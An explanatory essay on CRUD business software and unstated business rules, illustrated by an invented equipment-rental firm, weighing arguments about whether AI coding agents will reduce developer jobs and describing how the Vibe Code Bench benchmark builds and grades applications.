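# AI coding assistants, CRUD developers' jobs and the value of business-logic expertise

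## CRUD applications, business rules and the developers who write them

Much of the software that companies run keeps records and applies the company's own rules to them. A payroll program, for example, stores where each employee works and on what terms, then calculates their pay. Programmers call the record-keeping part CRUD, after the four basic operations: create, read, update and delete. AI tools can now write most of the code for those operations. It is less clear whether they can also learn the rules, and the jobs of the people who build such software may depend on that.

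A program of this sort is a line-of-business application, meaning software that runs an organisation's ordinary operations, such as orders, payroll or claims. Fowler (2003), in *Patterns of Enterprise Application Architecture*, uses the term "enterprise application" for much the same thing. He has no precise definition, so he gives examples. He includes payroll, patient records, shipping tracking, credit scoring and insurance, but excludes word processors, games, elevator controllers and operating systems. The programs on his list work with data, such as a customer list, that must be kept even though the company may replace the hardware or the whole application. Many such systems have hundreds of distinct screens, though a simple expense tracker for a small company also qualifies.

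### Records, forms and the four operations

One example is an invented firm that rents out construction equipment from several branches. Its program keeps its records in a database, which is like a set of tables, with a row for each thing and a column for each fact about it. Three tables are enough to start with.

Customers:

| Customer no. | Name | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Alder Roofing | Ordinary |
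| 42 | Pike Civil Works | Framework |

Machines:

| Machine no. | Description | Daily rate |
|---|---|---|
| 301 | Mini excavator | $200 |
| 302 | Plate compactor | $60 |

Rentals:

| Rental no. | Customer no. | Machine no. | Out | Due back | Returned | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9001 | 17 | 301 | 2 March | 6 March | 10 March | Returned |

The third table refers to the other two by number, so the firm stores Alder Roofing's name once, however often Alder rents. The clerk at the counter never sees the tables in this shape. She sees a form:

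```
NEW RENTAL

Customer    [ Alder Roofing         v ]
Machine     [ 301  Mini excavator   v ]
Out         [ 2 March ]
Due back    [ 6 March ]

            [ Save ]    [ Cancel ]
```

When she presses Save, the form sends what she typed to an endpoint, an address where the program accepts one kind of request. The code behind that address adds a new row to the rentals table. Everything she does with records uses one or more of the same four operations. The last column of the next table gives each operation's keyword in SQL, the language that most business databases accept.

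| Operation | At the counter | SQL keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Alder Roofing takes the excavator, and the clerk opens a rental | INSERT |
| Read | She looks up which machines are due back today | SELECT |
| Update | The excavator comes back, and she enters the date | UPDATE |
| Delete | She removes a booking that a colleague typed in twice | DELETE |

Persistence code stores and retrieves records and shows them on screen. It includes the tables, forms and endpoints, and varies little from one trade to the next. Writing about the packaged business software of the 1990s, Calçado (2025) remarks in *AI is not the engineer we wanted* that a video-rental program is not very different from one for running a bed and breakfast, once the details of the trade are removed. Both are forms over a database, and small companies could reuse the same architecture for different niches, with tools that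 even then simplified the CRUD part. The rest of the work consists of the trade-specific details that Calçado's comparison leaves out.

### What the firm charges for a late return

The rental firm has rules that nobody could read off the three tables:

- A customer gets one day of grace after the due date.
- Each late day beyond that costs 1.5 times the machine's daily rate.
- Framework customers, who have signed a standing agreement that covers many rentals, pay no late charge.
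- Only a branch manager may waive more than $500.
- Once the firm has invoiced a rental, nobody may change the record.

Each of these is a business rule, a statement of what an organisation requires, permits or calculates. In *Defining Business Rules*, Hay and Healy (2000) write that a rule describes a state of affairs that the business requires, suggests or forbids, but not the steps for bringing it about. They add that a rule exists before anybody writes it down, and that companies were following their rules long before analysts drew diagrams of them. A program's business logic is the part that carries out the rules. Domain knowledge is knowledge of how a trade or a particular organisation works, as distinct from knowledge of how to program.

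Alder Roofing returned the excavator on 10 March, four days late. Alder is an ordinary customer, so the late charge applies. One day is free and the other three cost 1.5 × $200 = $300 each, so the charge is $900.

Suppose that the person who writes this part of the program has seen the tables and has never heard the rules. The customer kept the machine for four extra days, and the machine costs $200 a day. Four times $200 is $800. It is a sensible guess, and a stranger to the firm could defend it. In code, the two versions differ by a few characters:

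```
late_charge = days_late * daily_rate                       # $800

late_charge = max(days_late - 1, 0) * daily_rate * 1.5     # $900
```

(The "max" in the second line stops the charge from going below zero when a customer returns a machine on time. The text after each # is a note for human readers, which the computer ignores.)

Both lines run without error, because a computer reports an error only when it cannot carry out an instruction, such as multiplying a customer's name by a date. The invoice looks equally professional in both cases, and Alder Roofing will not complain that its bill is $100 too low. Programmers write tests, small programs that run the code on a known case and compare the result with the expected one, but a test catches this mistake only if its writer already knew that the answer was $900.

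Even someone who has heard the rules can misinterpret them. "One day of grace, then 1.5 times the daily rate" could mean that the first day is always free, which is how this firm reads it, or that a customer who goes past the grace day loses it and pays for all four days, a total of $1,200.

The specification, which describes what the software must do, determines how much of this the programmer learns. It may be hundreds of pages long, or it may be one sentence from a manager who wants a system that tracks rentals and bills late returns. That sentence includes none of the firm's five rules, so each is an unstated rule, a business rule that the request for the software does not mention.

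Such a request may now go to an AI system. A coding assistant is an AI tool that helps write code, in its simplest form by finishing the line a programmer is typing. A coding agent plans the work, writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and makes corrections, over many steps and with little supervision. People often use "coding assistant" for agents as well. Because an agent runs its code and corrects it, it is well suited to fixing faults that the computer reports, but the computer reports no fault in the $800 version.

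### Five kinds of rule

The firm's rules, with one addition, fall into five kinds.

| Kind of rule | At the rental firm | What happens when the software gets it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: what must always be true of the records | A machine cannot be out on two rentals at once | Two customers turn up for one excavator |
| Calculation: how to work out one value from others | The late charge of $900 | A wrong amount goes out on an invoice |
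| Permission: who may do what | Only a branch manager may waive more than $500 | A clerk forgives the whole $900 |
| Allowed change of state: which step may follow which | Nobody may change an invoiced rental | The record no longer matches the bill that the customer holds |
| Exception: who or what escapes another rule | Framework customers pay no late charge | Pike Civil Works receives a charge that its agreement rules out |

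Hay and Healy classify business rules somewhat differently, into definitions of terms, facts that relate the terms to each other, constraints, and derivations (calculations or inferences). They treat permissions as one class of constraint, with the general form "(Only) x may do y". In their running example, an invented car-rental company called EU-Rent with 1,000 branches, only the manager of the branch that is giving up a car may assign it for transfer to another branch.

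Constraints are often the easiest of the five to build in. EU-Rent requires every car to have a registration number, and a database can reject a new car record without one and block anyone from deleting the number later. Some constraints begin as rules about people, though, and somebody has to translate them into rules about records. In one of Hay and Healy's examples, a company will not sell to customers with bad credit, so the software must prevent anyone from entering a purchase order when the customer's credit rating is too low.

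Rules about state changes depend on the order of events. A rental at the equipment firm goes from booked to out, then to returned, invoiced and paid. Hay and Healy list several patterns for such sequences, including records that may only move forward and "frozen" records, which nobody may create, delete or modify while some other record exists. The firm's last rule follows the frozen pattern, since nobody may change or delete a rental while its invoice exists.

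A calculation can look like common sense and still contain a figure that only the company could supply. EU-Rent charges by the hour for a car returned up to six hours late, and for a whole day after that. An experienced programmer might expect the charge to switch from hourly to daily at some point, but she couldn't work out the six-hour limit from her knowledge of programming or the general idea of car rental.

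Exceptions cause most of the trouble, and any of the other kinds of rule can have them. When an EU-Rent branch runs short of cars, a second set of rules replaces the ordinary allocation rules. The branch may use the cars it holds back for walk-in customers, downgrade a customer, or send out a car that is due for service, provided the rental will not take it more than 10% past its service mileage. If that fails, a third set applies, which includes renting a car from a competitor. Fowler explains how real companies acquire such exceptions. A salesman won a couple of million dollars of business by agreeing that a customer could make a yearly payment two days late to suit its accounts. A few thousand deals like that, each reasonable on its own, add up to what Fowler calls business "illogic".

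The number of business rules has little to do with the size of the system. Fowler compares an online shop, which may serve a huge number of users with fairly simple logic for orders and shipping, with a leasing system that has perhaps a hundred users at a time. The leasing system has harder rules, such as those for early returns and late payments, because leasing companies compete by offering small variations on earlier deals.

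All five kinds depend on the meanings of words. Fowler writes that one division of a company may count only people with a current agreement as "customers", while another includes those whose contracts have lapsed. The rental firm has to define "day" before it can start the calculation above. For example, it must decide whether the excavator is a day late if it is due on 6 March and comes back at eight the next morning.

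Some rules never enter the software, or enter it only as a checkbox. EU-Rent's staff must not hand a car to a driver who appears to be drunk, and a person at the counter has to judge that. Other rules are guidelines that a company would rather not enforce rigidly. In Hay and Healy's example, no more than 10% of rentals in a quarter should include a free upgrade. Management may want the program to send a warning when a branch exceeds the limit but still allow the next upgrade.

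### Where the rules are kept

Anyone who builds a line-of-business application has to find its rules first. According to Hay and Healy, rules sometimes originate in policy but more often arise from an organisation's day-to-day operation, and analysts usually begin with loose statements that mix several ideas. iHRIS's *Business Rules*, a guide for people who set up personnel software, lists things to look through, including legal requirements, policies and procedures, computations, approvals, and "unwritten practices". At the equipment firm, the rules are in five places.

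- Public law and trade practice. Tax on the rental charge belongs here, and so do any inspections that the law requires for lifting equipment. EU-Rent has a comparable group of outside rules: drivers need a valid licence, and insurance to the level that each country on their route demands. An outsider can look these up.

- Company documents, such as the price list, the branch manual and the framework agreements. They may be out of date, or differ from one another. Hay and Healy's own report has EU-Rent servicing its cars after 5,000 miles in one chapter, and every three months or 10,000 kilometres (about 6,200 miles) in an appendix.

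- Existing code. The firm may already have a legacy system, an old program that it still depends on and that nobody has documented well. If that program bills late days at 1.5 times the daily rate, the rule is there for anyone who can read the code. So are a great many decisions that were never rules at all. BRCommunity's *Business Rules vs. System Design Choices* gives the example "customers only have one address". No business would require that of its customers. Some programmer, probably, decided to record only one.

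- Records of past cases. Last year's invoices would show that ordinary customers paid for late days and that framework customers did not. They would also show every mistake that the branches made consistently, and in the data a consistent mistake looks much like a rule.

- People's heads. The senior clerk at the oldest branch has never counted Sundays as late days, because the yard is closed and nobody could return a machine. She has not written this down, and may not think of it as a rule until someone asks her about a rental that ran over a weekend.

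The firm has not yet decided some of its rules, so they cannot be found in its files, its code or anyone's memory. If a clerk waives $450 of Alder Roofing's charge in the morning and the other $450 in the afternoon, the $500 limit could apply to each waiver or to the whole rental. If Pike Civil Works' framework agreement runs out while one of the firm's machines is still on its site, the exemption could end then or last until the machine comes back. A branch manager may want to waive a charge after the invoice has gone out, which she has the authority to do, but nobody may change the record. People at the counter have dealt with such cases one at a time, if the cases have come up at all.

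A program has to do something in every case that reaches it, so writing one raises these questions. Hay and Healy noted that the constraints on a business often go unspoken until it is time to turn them into code. The programmer is then the first person who needs an answer. She can ask for one, or she can pick whatever seems reasonable and so set company policy without anyone noticing. The answers may also need revising, since Fowler warns that the only certain thing about business logic is that it will change.

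### Who writes this software

In-house IT staff write some CRUD applications for the bank, manufacturer or hospital that employs them. Outsourcing firms and consultancies write and maintain them for clients. Freelancers do the same on a smaller scale, often for companies with no programmers of their own. These developers differ in how easily they can ask about the business rules. An in-house developer at the rental firm can walk over to the senior clerk and ask about Sundays, while a contractor may have only the specification and a weekly call.

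US figures give a rough idea of the proportions. Computer systems design and related services, which includes much of the outsourcing and consulting, employed 29% of software developers in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Finance and insurance employed 11%, manufacturing 8%, and the management of companies 6%. Another 10% worked for software publishers, some of whom sell line-of-business applications as finished products. MyFuture's careers page *Software Developers* puts the self-employed, who include freelancers, at 3%.

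Official statistics have no category for CRUD developers, so none of these figures is a count of them. Industry categories group developers by employer. An insurer's developers all fall under finance and insurance, whether they maintain the claims system or write risk models. The current US occupational code for software developers covers both people who write business applications and people who write operating systems. Lightcast's *Computer programmers* shows that an earlier set of codes separated applications developers from systems developers, but applications include games as well as business software.

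The closest official description of CRUD work is for computer programmers, a separate occupation from software developers. It is also much smaller, with about 121,200 US jobs in 2024, compared with some 1.7 million for software developers in 2025. O*NET OnLine's *Computer Programmers*, from the US government's database of occupations, describes people who work from specifications written by others and may write programs "to store, locate, and retrieve" information. Inventory tracking is among the listed tasks. That sounds like CRUD work with the rules supplied by someone else, but the entry also describes programmers applying knowledge of the subject matter and consulting managers to clarify a program's purpose. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* notes that in some businesses their duties overlap with those of software developers. These official descriptions don't clearly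 separate the people who learn the rules from those who write the code, and neither do most offices.

The remaining estimates are guesses by people in the trade. The blog essay *do call yourself a programmer and other career advice* cites two estimates of the share of programming jobs that involve in-house software, meaning software for a company's own use, such as a travel expense form. The programmers and writers Patrick McKenzie and Joel Spolsky put the share at 90% and perhaps 80%, respectively. Both estimates are old, and in-house software is not quite the same as CRUD software, since many CRUD applications are sold to customers.

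## The argument that business knowledge protects these jobs

Developers who expect to keep their jobs often argue that AI can write code, but somebody still has to know what the code should do. *Why AI Isn't Replacing Software Engineers* (2026), a developer's essay, describes an AI tool that produces an endpoint, with validation and tests, in under a minute. The code is 80% finished, and the essay calls the rest "the part that always mattered". *No Work for Coders*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says that translating business needs into software design remains human work "for now". *The Specification Paradox* (2026) predicts that the main difficulty will move from writing code to correctly specifying "what should be built".

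Written out in full for line-of-business applications, the argument has five premises:

1. The work consists of persistence code and business rules.
2. AI can write the persistence code.
3. The rules rest on knowledge that AI lacks and cannot easily get.
4. Developers hold that knowledge, or employers need them to draw it out of the people who do.
5. Employers will keep paying about as many people to supply it.

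If all five are true, the number of jobs stays roughly the same. At the equipment rental firm, an agent would build the tables and the rental form. The firm would still pay a developer because she knows about the day of grace, or knows to ask the senior clerk about Sundays.

One premise can fail while the others hold. Perhaps AI will never learn a company's rule about Sundays, but one developer who knows it can now do the work of three. Without the last premise, which is easy to take for granted, the argument shows only that some developers will keep their jobs. The second premise is the least disputed. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and by the second survey 82% said they were spending less time writing code.

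### Brooks on essential and accidental difficulty

The argument draws on an idea from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986), which predicted that no single development in the next decade would make programmers ten times as productive. Frederick Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Essential difficulties lie in the software's concepts, how they fit together, and whether they are right. Accidental difficulties come from the tools, such as having to express those concepts in a programming language. Brooks wrote that the hard part is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it". For the late charge, deciding whether a customer who goes past the grace day loses it is an essential difficulty, while typing the formula is an accidental one.

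His prediction rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose that a fraction *a* of all the effort is accidental, and a new tool reduces that part to nothing. The work then takes 1 − *a* of the time it took before, so productivity rises by a factor of

```
1 / (1 − a)
```

If half the effort is accidental, even a perfect tool can only double productivity. A tenfold gain requires the accidental share to be at least nine-tenths, but Brooks believed that conceptual work already took most of the time. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay from April 2026, applies the same calculation to language models and argues that it is hard to see how anyone who accepts Brooks's distinction could put the accidental share that high.

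Some programmers put the accidental share of their work that high. In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, Dan Luu writes that accidental complexity has dominated every non-trivial problem he has worked on. He doubts that the essential part of one recent task came to more than 1%, which would allow a hundredfold gain in productivity. He adds that Brooks could count only the difficulties he could imagine removing, and dismissed whole classes of tools shortly before they improved. *The steady march of complexity*, an engineer's essay from December 2025, describes a fix that should have taken 15 minutes but took four hours because older features had tangled the code. By that estimate, about 94% of the job was accidental.

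Luu's examples are a search through server logs and a query about computing resources, and neither involves many business rules. The essential share of the work is probably larger in payroll or claims software, but nobody in this dispute has measured it.

Brooks's formula also applies only to tools that leave the essential part of the work alone, a restriction that matters more for AI than it did for the tools of 1986. An agent that reads last year's invoices and asks whether Sundays count as late days is working on the essential part, so the formula doesn't limit how much it could save there.

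### How developers spend their time

Surveys of working time offer a rough check on the first premise. *Today was a Good Day* (Meyer, Barr and colleagues) draws on 5,971 responses from professional developers at Microsoft. *Satisfaction and Performance of Software Developers during Enforced Work from Home* (Russo, 2021) is based on 192 software engineers, who were asked about the same activities in April 2020, during the first lockdowns. About 60% lived in Britain or the United States. *Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) is based on a survey of 484 Microsoft developers in June and July 2024. A dash in the table means there is no separate figure.

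| Activity | Microsoft, before the pandemic | 192 engineers, April 2020 | Microsoft, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 17% | 18% | 11% |
| Meetings | 15% | 8% | 12%, with other communication |
| Debugging and fixing bugs | 14% | 10% | 9% |
| Testing | 8% | 11% | – |
| Code review | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Specification | 3% | 5% | – |
| Designing new systems | – | – | 6% |

The pre-pandemic column comes from a table in Russo's paper, whose text gives coding as 15%. The 2024 figures are probably medians, since the five largest of the sixteen activities add up to only 43%. Only 8% of the developers Kumar and colleagues invited gave complete responses, and they responded during a company-wide push on security.

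Industry estimates of the share of time developers spend coding are similar. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* puts it at 16%, as does the research firm IDC's breakdown for 2024, according to ITC.ua (2025). Older findings vary more. Meyer, Fritz and colleagues recount one study in which developers spent most of their time coding and another in which they spent most of it reading documentation.

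Defenders of the argument like these numbers because a tool that wrote all the code would save less than a fifth of the week, though AI would save more if it also took over debugging and testing. But the same surveys give little support to the idea that developers spend the rest of the week on business rules. Specification takes 3% to 5% of their time, and the list of sixteen activities that Kumar and colleagues used has no entry for requirements.

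Some of the work on rules must happen in meetings. Developers and testers at the international company in *Understanding coordination in global software engineering* (2020) spent about two hours a day in meetings, including unscheduled conversations. That total could include discussions of business rules with a senior clerk as well as unrelated matters such as weekend on-call schedules. Stack Overflow's *Tell us what you really, really… do not want to spend time* (2025) reports an October 2025 survey of more than 800 developers, of whom 36% had to understand business problems and recommend solutions outside their company. They rated the time this took at 49 out of 100. Developers who worked on proprietary code rated the time that work took at 67.

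Hours are an imperfect guide to value. Asking about Sundays may take two minutes, and a wrong answer could affect every weekend rental for years. But employers hire people by the week, so a developer whose special contribution takes two minutes needs other work to do.

None of these samples separates out people who build line-of-business applications, and Microsoft mostly sells software to others. A developer at a hospital or an insurer may well spend more time on business rules.

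### Migrations, integration and two clerks pressing Save

Another objection to the first premise is that much of the work is neither routine storage nor business rules. Three examples from the rental firm illustrate this other work.

The first is a migration, which means moving records or a whole program to a new system. The firm's old program stores the customer's name as text on every rental, so one customer appears as "Alder Roofing", "Alder Roofing Ltd" and "Alder Rofing". The new database needs a single customer number for all three, and the branches have to keep renting out machines during the move.

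Integration connects the program to other people's software. The firm's accounting package might reject an invoice for a customer it has no record of, or accept the same invoice twice if the program resends it after a network failure.

Concurrent edits cause a fault that is hard to see in the code. Before the program saves a rental, it checks the firm's rule against renting out one machine twice, and the check is correct. Then two branches serve customers at the same time:

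```
10:00:01   North branch checks machine 301: free
10:00:02   South branch checks machine 301: free
10:00:03   North branch saves a rental to Alder Roofing
10:00:04   South branch saves a rental to Pike Civil Works
```

Both checks passed, so the firm has promised one excavator to two customers. The developer knew the rule, but she also needed to know that the database must either lock the machine's record during the check or reject the second rental when it arrives.

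Brooks would have called much of this essential. His essential properties of software include conformity, since software must fit other systems whose designers made arbitrary choices, and changeability, since successful programs outlive the machines and uses they were designed for. His essential difficulties therefore cover more than business rules. The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling* similarly argues that AI has made code faster to write but has not made it easier to understand a system or change it without breaking it.

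There may be a lot of such work. In the IDC breakdown, security takes 13% of developers' time, and deployment, release pipelines and two kinds of monitoring together take another 47%. The figures are suspiciously even, with every category between 10% and 16%, and they are too coarse to support firm conclusions. But they are evidence against the claim that everything outside the storage code is a business rule.

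The first premise is therefore false as stated, but that does not clearly help either side. Technical work of this kind could keep developers employed even if business staff supplied every rule. But the way to lock a database record is the same at every company, and an AI system can learn it from public manuals. Only part of the work requires knowledge of the particular firm, such as whether Alder Roofing and Alder Roofing Ltd are the same customer, or who gets the excavator when two branches have promised it. Business knowledge can protect that part and the work of supplying the rules, but the remaining technical work would need some other protection.

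### Three premises that opponents reject

**AI will learn the rules.** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has claimed that business rules will move out of applications and into AI agents. The best argument for rejecting premise 3 is that an agent can learn a firm's rules the way a newly hired developer does. She starts without knowing them and learns from the branch manual, the old program, past invoices and her colleagues. An agent can read the written sources faster than she can, and it can ask the colleagues questions.

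AI already helps with some of this work. A developer in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) used to spend days on documents, code and handover sessions, and now uses AI "to quickly understand the context". Participants in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) used agents to draft and validate product requirements documents. Even informal knowledge is often written down, and Stack Overflow notes that it can turn up in chat threads and support tickets.

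Brooks also unintentionally supports this side. He wrote that "the client does not know what he wants", and thought it impossible to specify a modern program completely before trying some versions of it, so he recommended building prototypes quickly. If AI makes prototypes nearly free, the clerk can look at an incorrect invoice the same day and point out the error.

Knowledge that never reached a document or a screen is harder to get. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) compares a system's code to the visible part of an iceberg, with the knowledge needed to maintain the system below the water. The developers in these studies use AI to learn faster. Their experience shows that the knowledge is becoming easier to get, but not that an agent would have noticed the gap without them.

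One objection is that business staff will give the rules to the AI directly, so people will still supply the knowledge but won't need to be developers. *The End of CRUD Apps as We Know Them*, an essay from April 2025, gives the hypothetical example of a furniture shop owner who tells an AI to keep a list of the tables in stock, with prices and quantities. The AI generates the database, the logic and the interface in seconds. *No Work for Coders* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that AI would make "everybody in the world" a programmer.

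Something close to this happened at Yahoo. *AI and the 'skinny hamburger, fat bun' problem* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a product designer there who prompted an AI model for structured logic. An engineer said the designer had in effect built a working programming interface, and called him "the most leveraged engineer on our team". This way of working is attractive because fewer people have to pass a rule along. When a clerk explains a rule to an analyst, who writes it down for a developer, each of them can get it wrong, so removing the analyst and the developer removes two chances of error.

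The furniture shop is a weak example, however, because a stock list has almost no rules. The designer at Yahoo worked in a product team whose engineers were still responsible for architecture and safety. A rental clerk working alone could check the late charge on a sample invoice, but she would have little reason to test what happens when two branches save within a second of each other. She might also fail to mention how Sundays are handled, because she has never thought of it as a rule. One developer in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) found code based on one's own specification "a lot less effort to review". A clerk would have that advantage only for the parts of the specification she knew to write.

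**Fewer developers will be enough.** Jack Dorsey, the founder of the payments company Block, announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026 and said that AI allowed "smaller and flatter teams". Whether AI was the real reason is disputed. But the economic case for needing fewer developers does not depend on Block, and it is compatible with every other premise of the argument that business knowledge protects these jobs.

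One person can share knowledge of a rule with any number of colleagues or agents, which isn't true of labour. Five developers may maintain the rental system and all know about the grace day, but the firm strictly needs only one who does, plus at least one backup to be safe. It employed five because there was enough code for five to write. Once a developer has learned a rule from the clerk and put it into the specification, the firm has a written record and needs her less for that purpose. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said that agents had reduced their workload. An employer could respond by giving developers time for better work or by employing fewer of them.

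This objection weakens the argument's claim about jobs more than the other two do, since those depend on what AI and business staff turn out to be able to do. It assumes only the second premise, which hardly anyone disputes, and a limit on how much software the firm wants.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's three layers

The best-known recent defence of software jobs relies on more than business knowledge. In their June 2026 essay *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that software work has three layers and that AI compresses only the middle one. The layers are kinds of work rather than stages, and a developer may move between them many times a day.

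| Layer | What it includes | At the rental firm |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding | Framing the problem, specifying, planning | Settling whether a late customer loses the grace day |
| Executing | Design and implementation | Building the tables, the form and the calculation |
| Delivering | Testing, verification, integration, maintenance | Making sure that the invoices are right, and answering for them if they are not |

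This scheme accounts for migrations and simultaneous edits better than the five-premise argument because it includes integration and maintenance. Both outer layers also need what Narayanan and Kapoor call deep human understanding of the code, the business and its surroundings. Business knowledge is therefore one of several things protecting these jobs.

They cite research in which coding took between 9% and 61% of developers' time. Their most direct evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. They conclude that the human work before and after coding is limiting releases. George Leimer, the product chief of Yahoo Finance, similarly told Lichtenberg that his team now finishes in 24 hours a cycle of work that used to take two weeks, and that delivery has become the main bottleneck.

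The GitHub result is good evidence that lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but weaker evidence about the size of the outer layers, because some of those lines may be padding. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers noticed code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. A bottleneck in early 2026 could also ease once teams learn to work differently or the tools improve.

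Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better AI would not remove the outer layers, because people are not there to make up for AI's limited capability. Once a company can delegate a decision to AI, so can its competitors, so the decision no longer gives it an advantage and people move on to harder ones. In delivery, somebody has to be accountable, and society can insist through law and shared norms that this be a person. They compare the future developer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

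An obvious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that AI already helps with deciding and checking. Willison (2026), a well-known developer whom they cite, responded that he uses it for both, though he thinks his deep understanding is still what makes him valuable. Agents that draft requirements also help with deciding. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because they expect people to delegate more decisions over time.

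A better reply accepts that people will go on deciding and answering for the results, and asks why those people should be developers. The rental firm already has somebody who decides when to waive a late charge, and she is a branch manager. If an invoice is wrong, the customer complains to the firm, whoever or whatever wrote the code. Nor is it clear that the firm will want ever harder decisions. It competes on the price and condition of its excavators, and a rental program that works may be all it wants. (Leasing companies, which win business with small variations in their terms, are a better fit for the theory.)

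Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possibility that experts in other fields, such as lawyers, will build their own software. "Maybe. But we'll bet against it," they write. People had the same hope for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL, but it failed because the barrier was skilled judgment, not syntax. This history gives their bet some support, though less than it seems to, because COBOL users still had to learn the language and got no help from it in clarifying ambiguous terms such as "day." Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the distinction may be semantic, and that today's software engineers may not be the people who adapt best to the new roles.

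### More software as a reason for more work

Even if the three-layer thesis is correct, the number of jobs could fall. According to Lichtenberg, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that execution was only about a third of the work. If AI reduced that third to nothing and the other layers, deciding and checking, stayed the same size, six people could produce the software that now takes nine. For all nine to keep their jobs, the company would have to want 50% more software, or the other layers would have to grow. Narayanan says they are growing, because when software takes less work to build, it is easier to start projects and harder to keep up with the deciding and checking.

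He and Kapoor also expect much more software. They argue that people buy a lot more of it when it becomes cheaper, and that the number of American programmers rose from almost none in 1950 to millions while programming became far more productive. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) shows early signs of this rising demand inside one organisation, where staff described much of their use of coding agents as work outside their usual tasks, including jobs they would otherwise have put off. However, they took on this work themselves, so the finding does not show that an employer would hire more people to do it.

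Brooks noted that in 1960, a company that bought a $2 million computer could afford another $250,000 for a payroll program that followed its own procedures. By the 1980s an office computer cost $50,000, and no buyer would pay five times that for custom software, so companies bought standard packages and changed their payroll procedures to fit. If AI makes custom programs affordable again, some companies may want software that follows their own procedures, which could create new demand for line-of-business software.

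On this view, developers' jobs could survive even if premises 3 and 4 fail because AI learns the rules or business staff supply them directly. But the jobs would survive only if each additional program still took some of a developer's time, such as for checking or integration. If the branch manager can get a sound program from an agent and take responsibility for it herself, the firm could have ten times as much software without any more work for developers.

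## Building an application from a complete specification

A branch manager can take responsibility for a program only if an agent can first build it correctly. This is easiest for the agent when she has written everything down: the three tables, the grace day and the 1.5 rate, who may waive what, and how Sundays count. AI then doesn't have to learn the rules by itself, so the question is whether it can write the persistence code (the argument's second premise) and also the business logic from the stated rules.

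### From one page to a running program

"Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to an AI instead of writing the code. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold et al., 2026) includes the instructions that an agent receives before it builds a web application from a short description. These instructions specify many of the technical choices. For example, the agent must keep the application's records in Supabase, which combines a database, log-ins and file storage. The agent cannot ask questions. For the rental firm, the work would go roughly as follows.

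The agent first reads the page and plans the tables, screens and kinds of user that the program needs. For example, the rule that only a branch manager may waive more than $500 implies log-ins and at least two kinds of user.

Next it writes the database schema, which defines the tables. For rentals, it might send the database this:

```
create table rentals (
  rental_no    integer primary key,
  customer_no  integer not null references customers,
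  machine_no   integer not null references machines,
  out_on       date not null,
  due_back     date not null,
  returned_on  date,
  status       text not null,
  check (due_back >= out_on)
);
```

The word "references" makes the database reject a rental for a customer or machine that is not in the other tables. The last condition rejects a due date earlier than the day the machine goes out. The agent can also add policies that determine who may read or change which rows of a table.

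The coding assistant then writes the forms, endpoints and calculations as ordinary text files, one of which contains the late charge as a single line.

Now the agent runs the program, and first attempts often fail. According to *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), Vals AI's results page for its own test, most models got the commands for installing extra tools wrong on the first try. Weaker models could spend many turns just giving the screens the database's address. The computer reports these errors, so the agent can read the message and try again.

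Once the program starts, the agent opens it in a browser, logs in, fills in forms and takes screenshots. If a button does nothing, the agent edits the files and restarts the program. It repeats this until it submits the work or reaches the five-hour limit.

Checking an application seems to matter more than editing its code. Across the 16 models that Tran and colleagues compared, the number of browser actions per application correlated strongly with the score (0.72), while the number of edits barely did (0.09). Because this is a comparison between models, it may only show that better models test more.

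*Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models, the newest from GPT-5.2's generation, on writing 38 whole software projects, mostly Python libraries and tools. The models wrote each project in a single pass, without running or correcting the code. No model passed more than 45% of the functional tests. Only 17% of the failures came from projects that would not install or start. In the rest, the program ran but did the wrong thing, crashed later or stalled.

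### What Vibe Code Bench measures

Vibe Code Bench has 100 specifications, half of them public and half held back for scoring. Of the 100, 24 describe personal applications, 45 describe products that a founder might build, and 31 describe internal business tools, such as one for tracking and approving procurement requests. The internal tools often have several user roles and are the closest to line-of-business applications. The agent works in a sandbox, cut off from real customers and money. The sandbox contains the database, a test version of the payment service Stripe, and a mail server that catches outgoing messages. Twenty-eight of the applications need payments, email or both.

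The specifications contain everything the tests require, which is the design choice that matters most for the argument about business knowledge. AI drafted them, product managers and engineers corrected them, and two senior project managers then checked them for missing information and ambiguity. Krishnan (2025), in *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, writes that independent developers should be able to build an application from the specification and pass every test. The benchmark therefore measures building and cannot measure whether an agent would discover an unstated rule. An equivalent specification for the rental firm would state the grace day and whether a customer who exceeds it is also charged for that day. A specification containing only "bill late returns" would not qualify, because one competent developer's application could bill $800 and another's $900.

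A second AI agent grades the result by using the finished program in a browser. It never looks at the code. Each application has between 6 and 23 tests, and each test is a series of steps. For the rental firm, one might look like this:

```
 1. Sign in as a clerk.
 2. Open rental 9001 for Alder Roofing.
 3. Enter 10 March as the return date and save.
 4. Verify that the late charge is $900.
 5. Try to waive the whole charge.
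 6. Verify that the program blocks the waiver.
 7. Sign out, and sign in as a branch manager.
 8. Open the same rental.
 9. Waive the whole charge.
10. Verify that the charge is now zero.
```

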